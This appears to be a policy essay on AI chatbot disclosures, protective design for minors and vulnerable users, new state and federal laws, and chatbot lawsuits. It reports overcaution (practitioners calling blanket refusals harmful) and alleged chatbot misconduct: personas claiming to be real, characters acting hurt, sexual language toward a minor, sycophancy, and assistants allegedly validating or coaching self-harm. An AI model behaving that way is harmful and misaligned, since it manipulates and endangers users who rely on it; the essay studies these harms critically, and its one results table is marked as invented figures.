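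Telling people that AI was involved can also make them like an exchange less. In a randomised British study that Koliou and colleagues describe, people judged a written scenario in which a patient consented to an operation. When the scenario attributed the conversation to AI, 87.6 percent considered the consent valid but only 59.5 percent were satisfied with it. Satisfaction exceeded 93 percent when the scenario attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon. The study doesn't show whether people would also have been less likely to follow the AI's advice.

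The most relevant experiment on reliance is still the low-stakes one with 669 writers. Two warnings did not reliably change their use of AI-written paragraphs.

A longer trial suggests why knowing a chatbot is a machine might not change how people relate to it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants over 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. But participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Participants presumably knew Replika was software. The trial didn't test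 a notice, so it can't show whether a reminder would have made a difference.

Almost all of this evidence appears to come from adults whose capacity nobody had reason to doubt. The consent research includes patients awaiting surgery, but being ill is different from being unable to decide. Koliou and colleagues warn that findings from simulated encounters with adults can't be assumed to hold for children or people with impaired capacity. None of the results above shows how a notice affects a child, a person in a mental-health crisis or someone with dementia, so a provider that cites them to support its notice for those users is guessing that they apply.

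### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, think compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They argue that reminders are unlikely to reduce the risk much for users who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, since these users already know what it is. A reminder could also add to the distress that led an isolated user to the chatbot. According to The Independent, he would be upset both by his original problem and by hearing that what he confides in is fundamentally different from him.

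Their other argument is about privacy. People who remember they are talking to a machine may feel freer to reveal intimate things, but a conversation with a chatbot lacks the legal protection of one with a doctor or lawyer, as WUWM (2026) reports.

Supporters of reminders can reasonably reply that some users don't already know what a truthful reminder would tell them. Thongbue Wongbandue repeatedly asked Meta's persona whether it was real, and many primary-school pupils were unsure whether smart speakers had feelings. Operators can't easily tell these users from the ones who already know, so a rule requiring reminders for everyone has some appeal.

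The argument about distress is harder to answer. Suppose a woman writes at two in the morning that nobody would notice if she were gone, and the next thing on her screen is "Reminder: you are not talking to a human." She could easily read it as confirmation that she is alone. Letting her believe that a person is listening would be worse, since she might rely on that person to send help. It is better to include the disclosure in an offer of human contact, such as "I'm a computer program, so I can't come to you or call anyone, but someone at this number can talk with you now." This satisfies the purpose of the rule, although the operator would still have to make the notice conspicuous enough to comply.

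Because of the privacy problem, the notice also needs a statement about who can read the conversation. This might discourage some teenagers from asking for help, but it would let them decide what to reveal.

Neither side has much evidence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo make their argument without running an experiment, and they accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want researchers to study which phrasing works best and how reminders affect emotional dependence. Legislators chose a three-hour interval without much evidence that it helps. The sensible course is to comply with the law and measure distress whenever testing a reminder.

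### How to test a notice

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By 2028, operators must also test their interfaces with representative samples of children and parents to make sure both groups can find and use the safety features. A company could pass such a test without learning whether its disclosure leads children to believe fewer wrong answers. To find that out, it needs to measure children's behaviour as well as their comprehension.

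1. Assign participants at random to see the notice or not. Without a comparison group, the company can't tell what the notice changed and what people already knew.
2. Remove the notice from the screen and ask participants to explain it in their own words. Decide in advance what counts as a pass. For the warning about errors, a participant should explain that an answer can sound right and still be false. Repeating "it makes mistakes" isn't enough.
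3. Ask participants how much they trust the assistant, and record the answer separately from comprehension.
4. Give them tasks in which the assistant is sometimes wrong and sometimes right, with an easy way to check. Count how many follow the wrong answers and how many reject the correct ones. A notice that makes people distrust everything hasn't helped them to spot mistakes.
5. Repeat the comprehension and behaviour tests a few weeks later with new tasks, without showing the notice again.

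The tasks should resemble real decisions but do no harm. Researchers could invent a medicine and a leaflet about it, have the assistant contradict the leaflet, and tell participants afterwards that the medicine doesn't exist. Some tasks should come at the end of a long conversation, since users may have stopped thinking about the notice by then. To test the line about agreement, researchers could have the assistant praise an obviously bad plan.

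Testing a disclosure on adults in general doesn't show whether minors and vulnerable users understand it. A provider should report separate results for nine-year-olds, 16-year-olds and people with mild dementia. Testing children requires their assent and a parent's permission. For people with dementia, the delay before testing might be ten minutes rather than four weeks, because the widower could forget the explanation within ten minutes. Researchers shouldn't deliberately mislead anyone in a crisis. They could instead ask people who have recovered from one to help write the notice and describe how they would have read it at the time, although their memories may be unreliable.

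### A notice that most people understand and few act on

In a hypothetical test, a company recruits 400 adults and shows its notice to half of them. Each participant asks the assistant about two fictional medicines, gets one wrong answer and one correct one, and can open a leaflet with one tap.

| Result (invented figures) | No notice (200 people) | Notice (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain correctly how the assistant errs | 110 (55%) | 180 (90%) |
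| Follow the wrong answer | 140 (70%) | 130 (65%) |
| Follow the correct answer | 184 (92%) | 176 (88%) |
| Explain correctly four weeks later | 108 (54%) | 130 (65%) |
| Follow a new wrong answer four weeks later | 140 (70%) | 138 (69%) |

The company could truthfully advertise that 90 percent of users understand its notice. Comprehension was 35 percentage points higher with the notice than without it, but the share who followed the wrong answer was only 5 points lower. That difference may be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from an increase of about 4 points to a decrease of about 14. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the company would need about 1,400 people in each group.

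The notice also made people slightly warier of the correct answer. It may have stopped ten people from following bad advice and led eight others to reject good advice. If both differences are real, the notice made people a little more suspicious in general but hardly better at recognising a mistake.

Suppose that 115 of the 180 people who explained the notice correctly still followed the wrong answer. Some may not have applied the warning to the answer in front of them, which is a failure of appreciation. Others may have applied it and decided that the risk was small. The company can separate these groups by asking participants, before revealing the error, how likely the answer was to be wrong and why they didn't open the leaflet. Someone who replies "I thought there was maybe a one in ten chance, and I was in a hurry" has accepted a risk, while someone who replies "It sounded sure" has not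 applied the warning.

After four weeks, the notice's effect on behaviour has almost disappeared, and about a third of those who saw it can't explain it. The company should no longer treat their acceptance at sign-up as informed. It could test putting the warning and a link to the leaflet inside each answer about medicines, and keep the change only if fewer people follow the wrong answers and people don't reject more of the correct ones.

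## Choosing protective design when consent is not enough

Even a notice that most people understand may do little to stop them following a wrong answer. A provider that discovers this can rewrite the notice, or it can change the assistant so that wrong answers are rarer or do less harm. The second approach is protective design, meaning features that reduce harm whether or not the user has read or understood a disclosure. A nine-year-old, a woman in a manic episode and a man who forgets the notice within ten minutes all depend on it, because they can't validly consent to dangers that a better design would have removed. Disclosure can't replace protective design where the provider could reasonably remove a danger, but it is still useful for dangers that remain.

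### Why a warning doesn't excuse a bad design

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) summarises American law on when manufacturers must pay for injuries caused by their products. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Under comment l to that section, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, and a warning that leaves much of the risk in place is not enough.

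Suppose a factory press can crush a worker's hand, and a cheap guard would prevent this without slowing the work. The manufacturer leaves out the guard and adds a sticker that reads "Keep hands clear". The worker has read the sticker and agrees with it. The design is still defective, because one day he will be tired or in a hurry.

The comment's reasons are that a warning may not reach the people at risk, that they may not notice it, and that they may have too little motive to obey it. All three apply to AI assistants, whether or not a chatbot is legally a product. A seven-year-old who borrows his sister's account has never seen the warning, and a 14-year-old who wants to get back to sleep has a motive to ignore it. Users who can't understand the warning have an even stronger claim to a safer design.

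The rule replaced a more lenient one in the 1965 Restatement, which let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe when used as directed was not defective. AI providers that treat continued use as acceptance make much the same assumption.

Some dangers persist even when users know everything a notice could include. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Another described a character that acted upset when told the user would be away for a while. These users would learn nothing new from a reminder that the character is software, so the provider has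 to stop the character from acting hurt.

### Residual risk and adults' freedom

Under comment l of the Restatement, which favors providers on this point, an adequate warning will normally make a product reasonably safe if no reasonable alternative design exists. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, so its maker can't design out the risk of cuts. Similarly, no known design prevents an assistant from ever making a mistake. A provider could eliminate wrong medical answers only by refusing every medical question, and people with nobody else to ask would then lose the correct answers too.

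Adults are also entitled to take risks. A healthy woman of forty may prefer a frank answer to a cautious one, even if others think that unwise. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, applies this to advice in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), arguing that people are free to search the internet for medical, legal or financial information, so they should be free to have a chatbot summarise it.

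This is a good argument against taking useful things away from adults. It doesn't justify a danger that brings the user no benefit, since nobody wants an assistant that is more likely to overlook a drug interaction. Flattery is a harder case because many people like it. ITIF concludes that removing sycophancy would remove much of chatbots' appeal, citing the study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. But if people enjoy what misleads them, a warning about it is unlikely to work. A provider could leave flattery out by default and let adults choose a warmer style, as ChatGPT already lets users choose between "personalities", which would respect the woman's preference without exposing a child to flattery.

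### Four options

A provider has four main ways to protect users who can't accept an assistant's limits.

| Option | Whom it protects | Whom it burdens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults for everyone | Every user, including minors and vulnerable adults the provider hasn't recognised | Adults who want fewer restrictions | The provider makes the defaults so strict that the assistant is less useful to everyone |
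| A separate mode for minors | Minors the provider identifies | Adults it mistakes for minors, and mature teenagers | It misses minors who pass as adults and does nothing for vulnerable adults |
| Restrictions triggered by signs of vulnerability | People of any age who show the signs | People it flags wrongly, and anyone who objects to monitoring | It misses people who seem calm |
| Exclusion | Minors who would have come to harm on the service | Minors who used it well, and adults who must prove their age | Minors lie about their age or move to a worse service |

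Safer defaults suit risks that everyone shares and that are easy to reduce. For example, an assistant could always ask what other medicines someone takes before it comments on a new one.

The other three options require the provider to sort people, so they work only as well as its information allows. Restrictions triggered by signs of vulnerability also cover adults. They could have applied to Thongbue Wongbandue, who told Meta's persona about his stroke and confusion. But they miss users who conceal their distress, and users who learn what triggers the restrictions may start concealing it.

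A provider can also combine the options. It could make medical answers cautious for everyone, limit violent role play to adults, and drop the romantic persona when a user seems confused. The provider needs to compare the four options separately for each feature, because a restriction that is reasonable for role play may be harmful for health questions.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI chose a separate mode, ChatGPT for Teens, and applies similar protections to accounts that its age prediction doesn't classify as adult. The restrictions it announced in January 2026 cover graphic violence, sexual, romantic, or violent role play, and content that promotes risky viral challenges or unhealthy dieting.

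A teenager in this mode can still ask about homework, a rash or a quarrel with a friend, which is the mode's main advantage over exclusion. Most adults face no restrictions, except those the software misclassifies as minors.

The teen mode does nothing for a 15-year-old whom the software misclassifies as an adult, and it was never intended for a confused man of 76. Restricting content also doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. A filter for violent role play, for example, doesn't make the assistant less likely to miss appendicitis, though a parent whose daughter uses the teen version might reasonably think its medical advice is safer.

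### Character.AI's restriction and what teenagers lost

Character.AI chose to exclude minors, but only from its main feature. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. They could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories.

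Exclusion is easier to justify for a character that acts as a friend or lover than for a general assistant, because the danger comes from the feature itself. Such a character encourages attachment when it works as intended. It can also fail badly, as in one account that Namvarpour and colleagues describe, where a character continued with sexual language and unwanted contact after the user said they were underage. No parent or child could sensibly agree to that risk in advance.

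Teenagers' accounts also show what they lose through restrictions. One user in the Reddit research wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Another said that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creativity rather than for sexual content. Several wanted limits on sexual material instead of a complete ban, and users who relied on an app wanted time to adjust and something to replace it. Someone else stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers or being identified.

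These accounts don't show how common such losses are. A language model inferred the writers' ages from their posts, and people who are upset about losing an app are more likely to post about it. The accounts also don't show that the app was good for the people who missed it. In the same collection, one user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. People that dependent may benefit most from stopping, but they may also be harmed most if they have to stop suddenly.

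Character.AI gave its teenage users a little under four weeks' notice before ending their access to chatbot conversations. How a provider withdraws a product matters as well as whether it does, as was also the case when researchers took a companion robot away from residents with dementia. A provider that excludes minors should let them save their conversations, reduce their access gradually, and refer those who used the chatbot for support to a person who can provide it instead.

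### How child-safety experts judged chatbots' replies

Many developers treat a refusal as the safe reply to a risky question. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, tested this assumption with 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot replies to each, during interviews in July and August 2025.

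The practitioners repeatedly described refusal as harmful. One called it a missed opportunity, and another feared it would teach a lonely child never to ask for help again. They also found dangers in replies that contained nothing prohibited. In one case, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot supplied them without remarking on the ages. In another, the chatbot told a child without enough food to talk to a parent, which one practitioner thought could be very bad advice if the parent was an addict.

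They preferred replies that named the risk, asked a question before advising and directed the child to a trustworthy adult. Most thought a chatbot should connect children with people who can help. They also cared about wording. A child who doesn't think of a relationship as abuse may ignore a number for a sexual assault hotline, and a young child will probably stop reading a long reply after the first paragraph.

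The practitioners didn't always agree. One considered it dangerous to send a particular child to her mother, while another approved of the same advice. They also judged single replies to invented messages, so their opinions don't show how a child would have reacted or what happens over a long conversation. Cha and colleagues still have good reason to recommend that developers judge a reply by whether it leaves the child better or worse off. By that standard, excluding children needs as much justification as any other design, since it amounts to refusing every question they might ask.

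### Adam's Law

In 2025, before he signed Adam's Law, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that ITIF describes as a ban on companion chatbots for users under 18. In his veto message, reproduced in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he argued that the state can't prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether", and promised a new bill the following year.

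Under Adam's Law, operators of companion chatbots can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Mondaq (2026) explains that operators will largely rely on the device's age signal to determine age in an app, but in a web browser they will have to meet the standard in the state's social media regulations. The proposed version of those regulations does not accept users' own statements of their age.

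From July 1, 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the assessment has to cover:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must explain how it evaluated these harms and then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it found. It has to assess a new model even if a parent who approved an earlier version never hears about the change.

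Operators that admit children must also set defaults that only a parent can change. By default, the chatbot sends no push notifications, limits a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones. For 16- and 17-year-olds, this memory can be on by default if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safety measures. A parent can also block access for a child under 16.

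OpenAI's first parental controls did nothing for a teenager whose parents never linked an account. Under Adam's Law, such a teenager keeps the strictest settings. That protects children whose parents aren't paying attention, but a 17-year-old who can't safely involve her parents can't get more than two hours of use.

The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat a child unless it is a regulated medical device, but it may give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and other unsafe situations. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly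 with a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. This exception would help the girl whose stepfather hits her.

The first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that comes later, and audits are then required every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which leaves out many smaller companion apps. The auditor reports on the operator's policies, its safeguards and the tests of whether they work, but the public sees only a high-level summary. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405.

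An operator that bars children must still determine users' ages and publicly explain how it does so, but it needs no risk assessment, parental controls or audit. Newsom vetoed a ban because it would keep young people away from AI, but his own law gives companies a financial reason to exclude them.

### New York's Article 48

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its term "covered AI companions" is misleading, because New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies it to any generative AI system that holds a conversation in ordinary language and adapts its responses, including ChatGPT and Claude. Customer-service, research and technical tools are exempt only if they can't discuss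 anything else.

An operator may not provide a list of unsafe features to anyone it knows to be a minor. It also has to use an accepted method to determine that a user is an adult before it provides them, and the user's own claim to be an adult isn't sufficient. If it doesn't want to check ages, it must remove the features for everyone. The banned features include outputs that:

- suggest the system is human, alive or has emotions
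- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- present the system's personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- raise the user's emotions beyond what a direct response requires
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults

Article 48 also bans features that promote self-harm or drug abuse, produce sexually explicit material, or put engagement ahead of the system's safeguards. The attorney general can add others by regulation.

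The most important provision for the validity of consent voids any contract term that waives liability for violating Article 48, or shifts it to someone else, in exchange for access. A provider therefore can't defend a flirtatious persona by showing that a 15-year-old agreed to the terms, even if her mother agreed too. But the provision covers only violations of Article 48. The article doesn't list an honest mistake about a medicine as a violation, so it doesn't prevent a provider from disclaiming responsibility for one.

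| | Adam's Law | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against praise that is excessive for the context | Banned |
| Memory | Off by default, with an exception for information needed for the child's safety | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |
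| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for actual harm from some violations | No express right |
| Terms that waive liability | No specific rule | Void |

Article 48's rule on memory could do harm. On a plain reading, it would stop ChatGPT from using its notes about warning signs in earlier conversations when the user is a minor in New York, and it has no safety exception. California's rule does, which is better, and New York's attorney general should consider whether regulations can achieve the same result.

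### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further than either state. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would require age verification for every user of companion chatbots and ban anyone under 18 from using them. ITIF reports that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, and still described it as a proposal in August.

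Unlike Adam's Law, the bill gives parents no role and doesn't let a company avoid age checks by making its chatbot safe for children. Its effect would depend heavily on which products count as companions. A ban on simulated lovers would take away little that teenagers have a good claim to. If the ban also applied to general assistants, it would cut off a 15-year-old who is afraid to ask anyone else whether she is pregnant.

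### Objections to the new laws

ITIF opposes most of what these laws do. It considers time limits a crude measure that children can evade by opening more accounts and that takes a decision away from parents. It calls sycophancy too vague to ban, since users differ on what counts as politeness and what counts as flattery. It also thinks age checks for everyone sacrifice adults' privacy. It would prefer an optional setting that marks a device as a child's, along with parental controls, lessons in digital literacy and rules on referring suicidal children to crisis services.

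The objection to time limits applies only partly to Adam's Law, because a parent who links an account can change the limits. The complaint about vagueness is stronger against New York, whose law bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, than against California, where the law covers only excessive praise. California's device signal for age checks is already close to the setting ITIF wants, and the main difference is that ITIF's version would be optional.

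ITIF's proposal depends on parents taking action, but only a small minority of parents used Snapchat's family controls. ITIF also dismisses warning labels, arguing that most users ignore them and children don't always understand them. If neither labels nor optional controls reach most of the children at risk, providers have to build in protection that works without anyone choosing it.

Business groups objected to the New York bill in particular. In May, the state's employers' association, the Business Council, predicted in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. Supporters describe the bill as a ban on features. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says it stops operators from offering minors features that simulate companionship.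 But the sponsor's own announcement, New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026), says it prohibits chatbots with certain unsafe features from serving minors, which is closer to its opponents' reading.

The final text favors the supporters' reading, because providers can lawfully serve minors if they remove the features. But some may decide that excluding minors is safer, since no company can guarantee that a general assistant will never flatter a 13-year-old or offer an opinion, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000. The attorney general could make exclusion less likely by making clear that a company with good safeguards won't be penalized for an occasional lapse.

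### A stomach ache at eleven at night

A user writes at eleven at night, "my stomach has hurt since this morning and now its really bad on the right side. what can i take so i can sleep". The account has no declared age and almost no history. The user could be a 12-year-old boy, a healthy 40-year-old woman or a widower with dementia. Pain that moves to the lower right side and gets worse can mean appendicitis, which needs a doctor that night.

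With safer defaults for everyone, the assistant starts by saying that this pain could be serious and a doctor should check it tonight. It advises against taking something and waiting until morning. One practitioner in the interviews found a reply about stomach problems in general too broad to be useful, so the assistant should address this particular pain. Another suggested giving answers for different ages instead of asking the child's age, so the assistant can add, "If you're under 18, wake an adult now. If you're on your own, phone for medical help." All three possible users get what they need, and the worst outcome for the woman is an unnecessary trip to a doctor.

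If an assistant has a separate mode for minors, its reply depends on a guess about the user's age. If it mistakes a boy with appendicitis for an adult and suggests an adult dose of a painkiller, he may take the wrong amount and go to bed instead of getting treatment. If it mistakes a woman for a teenager, it tells her to wake her parents, which is unnecessary but harmless. An elderly widower gets the adult version, however poor his memory is.

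Restrictions triggered by signs of vulnerability probably wouldn't apply here, because the message shows pain but no confusion or despair, and poor spelling is weak evidence that the user is a child. If he added "mum's asleep", the assistant would have a good reason to tell him to wake her, but it can't count on him to mention her.

Under exclusion, the boy gets no answer if he is honest about his age. He may then wake his mother, which would be the best result, or take whatever is in the cabinet. If he lies about his age, he gets the adult answer. A service that turns him away should at least display emergency numbers and tell him to find an adult if he is ill.

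The new laws would also affect the reply. Under Adam's Law, an operator that knows the boy is 12 must take reasonable measures to prevent the assistant from diagnosing him. The assistant can probably tell him that the pain could be serious and needs a doctor, but it can't tell him that he has a stomach bug. If he had already spent two hours on homework, the daily limit would stop him from asking, because the law has no exception for urgent questions. An operator should therefore keep emergency information available after the limit. In New York, the assistant could not present its advice as a personal opinion, so it should write "This pain needs a doctor tonight" rather than "I think you should see a doctor". If the boy had mentioned in yesterday's conversation a medicine he takes, the assistant could not use that information and would have to ask him again.

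## Terms of service, warnings and design in the chatbot lawsuits

When a family sues over harm to a child or vulnerable adult, the provider often relies on its terms of service. These may require private arbitration, cap what the company pays, forbid the use that preceded the harm and warn against trusting the chatbot's answers. A judge first decides whether the case belongs in court, and then whether the complaint describes a legal wrong, assuming the family's allegations are true. A judge or jury later weighs the evidence and decides who is responsible, which is called deciding the case on the merits. As of early December 2026, none of the chatbot cases described here had produced a finding on the merits, so the accounts of harm below are allegations.

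### Whether a minor's click binds

A minor in the United States can generally make a contract and cancel it later. This power, called disaffirmance, lasts through childhood and for a reasonable time after the minor comes of age. Until the minor cancels, the contract stands, and the company can't get out of it because its customer was too young. The power depends on age, not on understanding, so a 17-year-old who understood every clause has it and a confused 76-year-old man doesn't.

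The dispute usually begins with arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a judge and jury. Two recent rulings, one about a drone and the other about a game, reached different outcomes.

In Bishop v. SZ DJI, the plaintiffs bought a camera drone and later sued its maker over an injury. Only the son, a minor, had downloaded the drone's app and clicked to accept its terms, which included an arbitration clause. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a federal court in Texas refused in September 2025 to send the case to arbitration because the boy had validly disaffirmed the agreement. The court also rejected the argument that the other plaintiffs were bound because they had benefited from the contract, since the disaffirmance left no valid agreement to arbitrate.

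The US District Court for the Central District of California (2026) reached the opposite result in Garcia v. Roblox, a suit over a gaming platform's alleged misuse of data. A girl known as R.G. had played on Roblox since she was nine or ten. The family created an account for her in May 2023. A notice under the "Sign Up" button stated that clicking it meant agreeing to the terms, "including the arbitration clause". Her parents opened their own accounts in 2025.

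The court accepted that R.G. had shown by suing that she wished to disaffirm the contract, but still held her to the arbitration clause. Her parents had agreed to the clause, downloaded the app and supervised her use, so the court thought it fair to bind her through them. She had also kept using Roblox until September 8, 2025, months after the suit began, and a minor can't keep the benefits of a contract while refusing its obligations. The court sent the claims to arbitration but let her ask to add claims about any use after that date.

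Different state laws explain only part of the contrast. In Bishop, only the boy had accepted the terms, while both of R.G.'s parents had accounts. Under the Roblox ruling, a mother who sets up her son's account and watches how he uses it may therefore bind him to arbitration, whereas a mother who doesn't know he uses the service probably won't. Laws such as COPPA could, as a side effect, give companies more parental signatures to rely on.

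The court's test for agreement also depends little on whether the user understood the terms. Under California law, a user agrees if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user did something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed assent. R.G.'s lawyers objected that the sign-up screen presented dense legal terms to a child with no reliable check for a parent's consent. The court called this irrelevant because it had bound her through her parents, not through her own click.

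A binding click on the terms of service determines only who hears the case. The arbitrator still has to decide whether the company did anything wrong, and the Roblox ruling does not treat R.G. as having agreed to be harmed.

### A contract at 15 and a $100 cap

A mother from East Texas, known in court papers as A.F., sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in December 2024. She alleges that its characters exposed her autistic son to sexual exploitation and emotional abuse, encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, and that the contract capped the company's liability at $100. Her son was by then living in a residential treatment centre.

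A liability cap limits what a company pays even if it loses a lawsuit. It is the clearest example of a term that protects the provider without giving the user any information about the product. A 15-year-old boy could understand that the characters are fictional without realizing that he had agreed to accept no more than $100 for an injury. If he disaffirms the contract, the cap should be void along with the rest of it.

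Character Technologies set out its position in a motion from March 2025, which A.F. attached to her testimony. It also concerned a second plaintiff, an 11-year-old girl known as B.R. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both children agreed to the terms. The boy ticked a box when he created his account in 2023, and the girl passed a screen in 2024 which told her that joining meant agreeing.
2. The terms contain a delegation clause, which gives the arbitrator, not the court, the power to decide whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable.
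3. A minor's contract exists until the minor cancels it, so youth is a defence against enforcing the contract, and the arbitrator must rule on that defence.
4. Even if a court could rule on it, the children had not effectively disaffirmed, because they had enjoyed the service and intended to go on using it.

The second and third steps look circular. A child says he can't be held to a contract, and the company replies that the same contract determines who will hear his objection. Courts accept this because they treat the delegation clause as a separate agreement, which stands unless the child challenges that clause specifically. The motion cites two federal appeals courts that left age-based challenges to the arbitrator. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the same approach to two minors who had accepted Epic's and Sony's terms, and put their case on hold.

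The doctrine also applies to adults. The motion cites a 2002 decision by the federal appeals court covering Texas, which held that an arbitrator must decide whether a party lacked the mental capacity to agree. A man with dementia could therefore have to go through arbitration to show that he never validly agreed to it.

The fourth step is the least convincing for a product that users say they can't stop using. To prove that the boy wanted to keep the benefits of the contract, the company quoted his mother's complaint, in which she alleged that he will return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets". She meant this as evidence of harm. The company answered in a footnote that any addiction was for the arbitrator to assess, and that addiction wouldn't entitle a minor to keep a contract's benefits while cancelling it. That rule makes good sense for a teenager who wants a refund on a bicycle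 he plans to keep, but much less where continued use is the alleged injury.

Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports on a lawsuit that the parents of a 13-year-old girl filed against Google in November 2026 over its Gemini assistant. They allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt, and coached her to hide her distress. Her lawyers say that she never sought Gemini out and that it appeared in a Google search. A few months later she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and at one point she asked it how to stop. If a court counted those messages as acceptance, the children most dependent on the chatbot would have agreed most often. Google says that its AI search features connect people in crisis with real-world support.

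In A.F.'s case, Judge Roy Payne granted the request for arbitration in April 2025. His brief order refers to reasons he gave orally but doesn't explain them (MLex, *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims*, 2025). The family then began an arbitration to void the contract, and A.F. testified that the company refused to take part. By October the family had obtained a partial award (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). The arbitrator found that the claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and a magistrate judge let one minor's case resume in court (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

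The finding concerned only what the clause covered. It did not settle whether a 15-year-old can cancel such a contract, whether a $100 cap is enforceable, or whether the characters harmed him. The family had to spend about six months arguing about the contract before their claims about the product could be heard.

### Adults who were ill when they agreed

Contract law gives vulnerable adults much less protection. Under section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law, a person with a mental illness or impairment can cancel a contract if the condition left them unable to reasonably understand its nature and consequences. They can also cancel if they understood the contract but couldn't act reasonably, and the other side had reason to know this. If the terms were fair and the other side didn't know of the condition, the power to cancel can lapse once the parties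 have carried out the contract.

Each case needs proof of one person's condition at one time, whereas a minor can disaffirm by proving only a birth date. The woman with bipolar disorder who accepted her assistant's terms in March, when she was well, would almost certainly still be bound in July. If she first signed up during the manic episode, she could probably still understand that she was opening an account, so she would have to show that the provider had reason to know she was ill, and a sign-up page collects no information that would show this. The widower with early Alzheimer's has a better argument, and if his daughter accepted the terms while setting up his kitchen speaker, he may not have agreed to anything.

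Providers also change their terms, and may treat continued use as agreement to the new version. Goldman, an expert who spoke to KQED about a case against the AI company xAI, called this a major unresolved question. Goldman said courts are "inconsistent" on it and that much depends on how the screen looks. If the woman's provider updated its terms in July, the fact that she was thinking clearly in March would hardly prove that she accepted the new ones.

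### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Once a case is properly in court, a company can use the same terms of service to argue about who is to blame. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* names the parents as individuals and as successors to their son's claims, so his conduct, as well as theirs, matters to part of the case.

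Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family alleges that ChatGPT became the teen's confidant and therapist and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also argue in the complaint that an alternative design was feasible. They say OpenAI could have stopped such conversations and flagged them for human review, because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

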